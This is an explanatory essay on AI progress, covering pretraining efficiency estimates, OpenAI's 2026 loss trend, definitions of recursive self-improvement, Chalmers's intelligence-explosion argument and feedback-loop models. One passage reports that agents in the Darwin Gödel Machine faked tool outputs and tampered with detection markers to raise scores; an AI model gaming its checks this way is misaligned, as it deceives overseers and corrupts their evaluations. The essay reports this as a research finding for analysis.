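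| Estimate | Target or scale | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Frontier budgets, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | $10^{16}$ operations | 2012–2023 | about 1.3-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Patel and Han | $10^{19}$ operations | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |

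The experiment's main limitation is its size. Its budget of $10^{19}$ operations is about a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so even the oldest collection was big enough. The experiment therefore measured the quality of the newer collections but not the benefit of their larger size. A run with trillions of tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText hundreds of times.

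But quality may matter less in a large model. Patel and Han point out that a small network has little room, so what it learns has to be chosen carefully, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. These effects pull in opposite directions, so the 12-fold figure may be too high or too low for a frontier model.

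Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered, because they think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As networks and clusters of chips grow, the adjustments to the parameters can become far too large or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and some calculations become impossibly slow. Much of the research on models removed these obstacles. FlashAttention, for example, does the same arithmetic as the method it replaced but moves less data in and out of memory. A comparison at $10^{19}$ operations shows almost no benefit from such work, because runs that small rarely hit the obstacles. If the 2019 recipe would have failed at $10^{26}$ operations, we can't meaningfully calculate how much compute the 2025 recipe saves at that scale.

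If pretraining continues to improve through better data, further progress depends on finding more of it. The web grows slowly compared with training budgets, and filtering a fixed collection has limits. Companies also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well that works. They relay a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that improving data is well suited to automation, because a machine can propose a filter, train a small model on the filtered data and check whether the model improved.

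### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

None of these estimates covers the sharpest recent change. In February 2026, the yearly decline in OpenAI's loss went from 0.022 to 0.156. Cotra and Denain of METR estimate that the decline became about seven times faster, but other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times.

The slow years before 2026 are as puzzling as the fast ones. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With OpenAI's exponent of 0.050, that growth would lower a fixed design's loss by about 7% a year, or roughly 0.06 at OpenAI's level. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell only about a third as fast, even though its methods were presumably improving too. Over the whole period, from GPT-3.5 at 0.99 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 in November 2026, the loss fell by about 6% a year, close to the rate expected from compute growth alone. The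 exponent was fitted to different text, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that OpenAI fell behind an ordinary trend and then caught up.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers roughly this explanation as the default against which to judge others. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then scaled up in several steps with computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for a training run of the largest size, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months.

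The numbers fit this story fairly well. Reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times the compute under the same scaling law. Two years of better methods at Ho's 2.83-fold a year would supply a factor of eight, so OpenAI would only have needed about four times as much training compute as before. But if the loss has a floor, and the excess above it falls as the sixth root of compute, the same reduction takes between about 7 times the compute, with a floor of 0.4, and more than 40 times, with a floor of 0.6. The story is compatible with most of that range, so it is plausible, but the fit isn't strong evidence for it.

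If delayed scaling and a backlog of research caused the fall in loss, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used them up. It hadn't slowed by November, when OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the new pace, that model was about ten weeks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a normal lead for an internal model.

AI assistance would matter most for an intelligence explosion, because better models could speed up research and keep the loss falling. Coding agents became much more useful shortly before the loss began to fall faster, but the timing is weak evidence that they caused it. People also credit coding agents for the faster rise in Anthropic's capability scores since late 2025, but nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when agents were too poor to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up may have come later because it scaled up reinforcement learning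 later than OpenAI did.

The companies have better evidence, but little of it is public. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If Pachocki is right, AI's largest contribution to pretraining is still to come, though it may already have made a smaller one.

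The break could also be partly a measurement artefact, if OpenAI didn't correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. Its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice as large as GPT-4's, tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the same code took 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96 under the new tokenizer, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be a larger improvement than the chart shows. Correcting for this would make progress before 2026 look faster and reduce the sevenfold speed-up to roughly fourfold. The fall in 2026 would be just as steep, unless OpenAI later switched to a tokenizer that cuts text into more tokens.

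### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check, because Anthropic measures its models on different code and didn't have OpenAI's problems. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, the three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had 0.279, Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 had 0.237 in November. An unreleased model from November had 0.225. The levels can't be compared with OpenAI's, but the annual falls can be compared roughly if we divide each by the loss at the start of its period.

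| Models | Period | Fall per year | Share of starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2% |
| OpenAI | Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% |
| Anthropic, released | March 2023 to April 2026 | 0.020 | 7% |
| Anthropic, released | April to November 2026 | 0.022 | 9% |
| Anthropic, with the best internal model | April to November 2026 | 0.043 | 17% |

Anthropic's released models improved only slightly faster than before. Adding the internal model makes the recent pace look as fast as OpenAI's, but this mixes release dates with the dates of internal models. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, three months before it released Fable 5.2 with almost the same loss. A line from a released model to an internal one looks too steep because only the first date includes the delay before release. OpenAI's row excludes its internal model, so 9%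 is the fairer comparison. The loss of the three internal models fell quickly, from 0.238 to 0.225 between August and November, but three points over three months are very limited evidence.

METR's researchers came to a similar view in an update to their analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. This favours the catch-up explanation for most of OpenAI's break from trend, since a shared cause, such as better coding agents, should have changed both companies' trends by a similar amount. There could still be a smaller shared effect. Anthropic's recent speed-up, if it is real, needs some other explanation, since Anthropic didn't have two years of stalled pretraining to make up for.

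OpenAI could settle part of the question with a larger version of Patel and Han's experiment. It could train one model using its 2024 recipe and data with 2026 amounts of compute, and another using its 2026 recipe and data with 2024 amounts. It could then estimate how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods and data, except for gains that need both. To learn whether people or machines found the better methods, the company would also need records of who proposed and tested each change.

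### Why capability scores show no matching break

Anthropic's capability scores rose at a steady rate into 2026. They rose by about 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, and by about 23 points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The Epoch AI and METR indices were just as steady in 2026 and show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss.

METR's tentative explanation, in its note of 5 December, is that OpenAI's models improved at using long answers before they improved at prediction. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so if this is right, a test with tighter restrictions should have shown less of the speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It was the only one of the four measures Epoch AI examined in April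 2026 that showed no acceleration. But WeirdML limits the number of attempts, which isn't quite the same as limiting the length of an answer. Epoch AI also suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for this kind of task, and it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Anthropic's models show more directly that capability can change while loss barely changes. The August internal model and Fable 5.2 had losses of 0.238 and 0.237 but scored 175.8 and 179.4. Three months of work on something other than prediction, probably reinforcement learning, may have produced most of the 3.6-point gain. If companies can make gains of that size between pretraining runs, a capability index can look steady even when the sources of progress change greatly.

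## Growth in a fixed design and self-improvement

A capability score can rise because a company bought more chips, because its engineers found a better training method, or because a model found one. The scores may look identical, but the prospects for further gains differ. Three questions tell the cases apart:

1. What changes? It may be the resources a system uses, its weights (another name for the trained parameters), or its design, which includes the architecture, the training method, the data recipe and any program code around the model.
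2. Who brings the change about?
3. Does the gain make the next gain easier?

Growth in a fixed design means adding resources without changing the design or training method, though training a larger network still produces new weights. Self-improvement means that a system changes its own design or training and so becomes more capable, or produces a more capable successor. It is recursive if each gain helps produce the next.

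A compiler shows why the third question needs its own answer. Compilers translate programmers' code into instructions for a chip, and an optimizing compiler makes those instructions run fast. A compiler is also a program, so it can optimize its own code. The new version runs faster but is no better at optimizing. If it compiles the same source code again, it produces the same program, so the improvement stops after one round.

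### Competing definitions

Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and think he may have coined it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes as a general intelligence that improves itself by rewriting its own source code. In 2008 he described the loop more fully. An AI gets better at writing the parts of an AI's mind, uses this skill to rewrite its own, and so becomes even better at rewriting itself. He contrasted this with human history, in which writing and science have made people better at making discoveries but nobody has redesigned the human brain.

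On that account, a change counts as self-improvement only if it affects whatever does the improving. Yudkowsky took a broader view in a 2013 paper, where he asked how much a machine gains by using its thinking to produce larger brains, faster brains or better designs. On this view, extra hardware counts if the machine's own work produced it.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes three kinds of program. The first only modifies its own code, as viruses do to avoid detection. The second tunes itself within a design someone else chose. The third, recursively self-improving software, could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly, with each version better than the original at producing later ones. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the third kind at the time.

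Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a hammer that a blacksmith uses to make better hammers. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Neither definition depends on whether progress speeds up. A fully automated laboratory could make fewer discoveries each year, while one where people still do a tenth of the work could make more. Cunningham's group therefore asks about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing.

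The word "self" is also ambiguous. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, use it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include people, laboratories and computers. This makes sense for measuring feedback, but it makes the second question trivial, because if the "self" is the company, then everything its researchers discover is self-improvement.

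### Six cases

| Case | What changes | Who changes it | Does it help with the next gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People train the same network ten times larger | Resources | People | Not by itself |
| A system rents ten times more hardware for itself | Resources | The system | If it earns enough to rent more |
| AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learns from games against itself | Weights | The program, following a fixed rule | Yes, until it levels off |
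| AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, speeds up the training of the models it runs on | Training code | The agent, on tasks that people set | Very slightly |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine, another coding agent, rewrites its own code | Agent code, but not the model | The agent, within a fixed search procedure | Yes, in an 80-round experiment |
| A model writes its successor's training data | Data, and so the successor's weights | The model and people together | If something can check the data |

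The first case is growth in a fixed design. The larger network would help with the next gain if people used it for research, but they might not.

Renting hardware is harder to classify, although Good would have counted it as self-improvement. More chips alone don't enlarge a trained language model's network, but they let it run more copies or write longer answers. Suppose the model sells this work and earns $1.20 a month for every dollar it spends on computing. If it reinvests everything, its computing power grows tenfold in about 13 months. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, as Sam Altman suggested, capability rises at a steady pace. This is the same feedback loop a shop uses when it reinvests its profits. For progress to accelerate, the extra capability would also have to raise the profit margin.

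A faster feedback loop is possible if the AI designs the chips it runs on. Chalmers (2010) describes this "speed explosion" in *The Singularity*, and the argument goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that chip designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that human-level AI running on those computers takes over the design work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. The AI's own design could stay the same throughout. Someone would still have to build each generation of chips, though, and Genewein and colleagues point out that faster thinking doesn't speed up manufacturing by the same amount.

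### AlphaZero and the limits of a fixed rule

AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses those suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to give more weight to the moves the search found and to predict the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

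DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, after about four hours of training without human games. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. Each gain helped with the next, but the program could not change the network's architecture, the search method or the learning rule, and its progress in chess eventually levelled off. By Yampolskiy's classification, it tuned itself within a design that people had chosen.

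Genewein and colleagues offer a useful comparison with human evolution. They divide recursive improvement into three kinds:

- The genetic kind changes the code or hardware of future systems, as evolution changed the human brain.
- The memetic kind passes on knowledge, tools and data, as culture does.
- The cooperative kind divides work among specialists and reinvests the resources this saves.

AlphaZero is an example of the memetic kind with a "fixed 'genetic' setup". The comparison weakens Yudkowsky's emphasis on redesigning the brain, because culture took people from stone tools to computers while their brains stayed nearly the same. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this took thousands of years.

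### AlphaEvolve and a one per cent saving

AlphaEvolve changes program code instead of weights. As Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains, two of the company's Gemini models propose programs, and automatic tests run and score them. A database then selects promising programs to show the models when they write the next batch.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network. This made one routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

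The faster routine does the same arithmetic sooner, which gives Gemini the equivalent of about 1% more compute. With OpenAI's compute exponent of 0.050, that would lower the loss by about 0.05%. Matching a tenfold increase in compute would take around 229 savings of this size. AlphaEvolve helped to improve its successor, but this contribution is far too small to produce an intelligence explosion.

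AlphaEvolve's effect on the pace of engineering may matter more. Google DeepMind reported that optimizing such routines took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. It had also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, doing in two days what had previously taken months of concerted human effort. But AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a program can check. An engineer can easily write a test for whether a routine runs faster, but nobody has a quick test for whether a new architecture will make a large model more capable.

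### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the usual picture of self-improvement. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test, because such proofs are impossible in practice.

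They began with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it act. The model was an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. At first the agent could only run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on coding problems. It kept any agent that could still edit code, even one with a low score, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible.

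After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the rate from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had written themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to attempt a task several times, using a model to choose the best attempt.

One comparison tests the third question directly. The researchers ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote every modification. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. But the full system chose which agents to modify by their coding scores, and coding isn't quite the same skill as improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*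 (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Its designers had found that a high-scoring agent may still produce poor descendants.

Zhang and colleagues also put different models inside the original agent and the best one found for SWE-bench.

| Underlying model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
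| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved code also helped models that had played no part in developing it, so its benefits weren't specific to one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the original code, but 9.5 percentage points better when both used the evolved code, which suggests that its extra ability was of little use without good tools. But that ability came from Anthropic. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have produced it because it never changed the model's weights.

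The researchers could have let the agent rewrite a model's training program too, but they judged this too expensive. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still fell short of the best commercial ones. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. By Yudkowsky's 2008 standard, then, most of the system that produced the improvements stayed as people had made it.

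A higher score isn't always a real gain, either. The blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that, according to the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, agents faked the output of tools and tampered with the markers meant to reveal this. It argues that such loops improve whatever their judge measures, so the judge must be out of the system's reach. The results with other models are reassuring, because useful tools are more likely than tampering to transfer to another model.

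### Writing a successor's training data

A model can also improve its successor without changing any code. It uses a lot of compute to write many long answers to each problem, and a checker picks out the correct ones. The successor trains on those and learns to give such answers more quickly, so it can use the same compute on harder problems. This is much like AlphaZero's loop, and Genewein and colleagues think something like it is plausibly already under way.

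It could matter more than AlphaEvolve's 1%, because better data accounted for about two-thirds of the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured in small models. However, most writing can't be judged by fixed rules, as the result of a chess game can. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models stop improving and can get worse. Even with a perfect checker, a model gets no correct answers to learn from on problems it never solves.

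How much credit the old model deserves for the new one depends on how much of the process it controls. If people choose the problems, build the checker and decide when to train, the old model is more like a textbook author than a designer. If the old model does all of this, it controls its successor's data recipe, which is part of the design. If a company collects web text that happens to include chatbot output, the old model has influenced the new one, but hardly anyone would call that self-improvement.

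### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

These systems show that machines can improve parts of their own design. Good's argument also requires the improvements to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people. Chalmers, a philosopher, sets out the argument in a form that shows where it could fail. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

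1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as wars, laws or a lack of motivation. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true without anything as sudden as an explosion.

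For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

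The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. Having children is not an extendible method, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulating a brain isn't one either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But he expected that if people created AI by machine learning, they could soon improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process.

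The third premise contains Good's idea. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and $\delta$ is the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least $\delta$. AI₂ then creates AI₃, and so on. Enough steps of this size add up to AI++. The argument relies on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

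Chalmers thinks diminishing returns, with each generation gaining less than the one before, may be the most serious threat to this thesis. He replies that small differences among people can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example shows that design ability can rise steeply with intelligence at one moment in history, but not that returns stay high after each generation of machines has used up the easier improvements.

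The argument also needs a unit of intelligence, and Chalmers admits that a suitable change of scale would make it fail. He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence and needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability and is linked to other abilities people care about. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests the first condition on a small scale. Better programmers did produce better programmers, but we can't tell from 80 rounds with a frozen model whether the returns were proportionate or how long they would last.

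### Is scaling an extendible method?

Scaling seems to fit Chalmers's definition well, and Chalmers himself mentions extending the learning process. A company that had trained a human-level model could use the same recipe with ten times the compute. The scaling laws suggest that the new model would predict text better, and it would probably be more capable too.

Models trained on human work can already go beyond human results. Genewein and colleagues cite a computer-checked AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text includes only the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. They suspect that a model needs its own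 contact with the world to form new concepts. Lerchner's barrier may still limit models in this way, but given the proof, it no longer looks like a good reason to deny the second premise.

The third premise is different. Suppose a fixed recipe produces a machine that scores 100, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. People train a machine that scores 100, and then use ten times the compute to train one that scores 110. If the second machine takes over the training and uses the same recipe and compute that produced it, it will produce another machine that scores 110. Its extra intelligence makes no difference, because under a fixed recipe the score depends only on compute.

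Chalmers's third premise requires that a more intelligent designer can create something better than a less intelligent one could. Pure scaling breaks this link between intelligence and design ability. People with money can use it to take machines past the human level, but this doesn't make the next step any easier. J. S. Hall similarly argues that if people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI could build another at the same level, but this doesn't imply that either could keep improving itself without limit.

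Five more tenfold increases in compute would also raise the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $100 trillion at constant chip prices, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues break down the recent growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which multiply to about 11-fold. At those rates, effective compute grows tenfold in about a year. If algorithms stopped improving, that would take 21 months, and if spending also stopped growing, nearly six years.

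An intelligent machine could restore the missing link by obtaining more compute, either by earning money or by designing better chips. It could also improve the recipe, which could work on a fixed stock of chips. At a threefold improvement each year, researchers need about two years to make algorithms ten times more efficient, and a machine that was better at this research might need much less time. Either way, the proportionality thesis then depends on how well the machine does business or research, which a scaling law doesn't measure.

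### Whether the distinction matters

Someone could accept all this and still think the distinction matters little, because if machines far surpass people, the consequences for everyone else may be much the same whether the machines designed their successors or companies just bought more chips. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling, recursive improvement, new paradigms and large groups of cooperating agents as separate routes to superintelligence, but expect progress on several at once, with each helping the others.

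They also give a strong argument that scaling might be enough. If millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI each ran orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, no single copy would be more intelligent than a person, but it seems hard to deny that the copies together would be superintelligent. They think the main question is perhaps whether scaling can continue for long enough.

Part of this is a difference in definitions. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, and fast copies could meet that standard. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as intelligence, so for him the same copies would not be AI+, although he accepts that great speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. The DeepMind definition is probably more useful to someone worried about machines taking their job or defeating them in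 a war.

The distinction still matters for forecasting. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling is the only one of their routes with a historical record to which forecasters can fit a model, while recursive improvement has no precedent. Forecasters can't tell which of the two is happening just from a rapid rise in capability. In Burtsev's model, extra compute can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. The distinction also matters for regulation, since a cap on compute would be less effective against a system that was finding better designs on the chips it already had.

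Scaling could also lead directly to self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by reassigning chips from other work. The copies would come from scaling a fixed design, but they would work on changing that design. The company would have to keep some chips free for their experiments.

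## When feedback would produce an explosion

A company that trains the same design on more chips each year gets better models only as fast as the chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. If compute grows fourfold a year, a fixed design gains about nine points a year. If the supply of new chips stops, the gains stop too, however capable the latest model is.

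Feedback begins when the model can influence the training recipe or the compute budget. It might find better training methods, earn money for more chips, or help design and build those chips. None of these loops automatically leads to an explosion.

### Better methods on the same chips

Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, provided the new methods reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next doubling usually takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if that doubling takes less than twice as much work, because the doubled workforce finishes it sooner, and slows if it takes more than twice as much.

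The return to research, $r$, expresses this as a number. It is the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count effort cumulatively, because today's methods build on all the earlier work. If $A$ is efficiency and $S$ is the total effort so far, then in suitable units

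$$A = S^r$$

The AI researchers add to $S$ at a rate proportional to $A$, so $dS/dt = kA$ for some constant $k$. Combining the two equations gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = rkA^{1-1/r}$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so efficiency grows faster the higher it gets. If $r$ is 1, growth is steady, and if $r$ is less than 1, growth slows. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 12 months.

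| $r$ | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | First three doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6 |

With $r = 2$, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take a total of only $12/(1 - 0.71)$, or about 41 months. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and treats the date as a limit before which some factor missing from the model must take over.

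The example also assumes that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work, though in practice they may. If doubling the workforce raised its monthly output by only 41%, the threshold would still be $r = 1$, but with $r = 2$ the first three doublings would take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the whole series would take 75 months.

Nobody has measured $r$ for AI systems doing AI research. The available estimates are based on research done by humans. Davidson and colleagues list 1.4 for training image-recognition networks, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Better methods make models more capable as well as cheaper, which raises the estimate. Limited compute for experiments lowers it. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A review by Daniel Eth and Davidson suggested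 0.5 to 2, which covers every row of the table. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. Suppose full automation made research ten times faster overnight, so that the next doubling of efficiency took 1.2 months instead of 12. Even with $r = 0.5$, the first four doublings would take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. Efficiency would rise 16-fold in 18 months, instead of the four years needed at the old pace, but progress would keep slowing.

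Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the software loop with constant compute, and treats the initial jump separately from the later returns. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought the most likely outcome was three years of progress in one year, and that ten years in one was also possible.

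### Multiplying the links in the loop

The worked example assumes that research effort rises exactly in step with efficiency. In reality AI does only part of the research, and a more capable model may help with that part a lot or a little. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates without outside help if

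$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. In the worked example their product was 1, so only $r$ mattered.

The team set $r$ at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. It also assumed that 1% more efficiency adds as much to Epoch AI's index as 1% more compute, about 0.065 points. For a 1% efficiency gain to lead to a further gain of more than 1%, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by more than 1%, which is about 15% per full point.

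The estimated productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, while the threshold rate would have compounded to roughly tenfold. At 9% per point, the product of the three links is about 0.56. If the numbers of people and chips didn't grow, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took 16 months and then one that took 22.

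This result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold.

The value of $r$ is just as uncertain. Some estimates put efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is lower than calculated.

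In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose, and they don't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The condition can also hold for an industry when it fails for every company in it. Burtsev models improvements that spread between laboratories. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but each unit leads to 1.1 further units across the two, which would not show up in a measurement made inside one company.

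### Research that needs experiments

A machine can think of ideas for training a model much faster than anyone can test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the output.

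The difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of labour and research compute, which are equally important, and then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute.

| $\sigma$ | Effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |

In the last row, even infinite labour would only double the effort, so a software loop would accelerate only if new methods became easier to find as old ones accumulated. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

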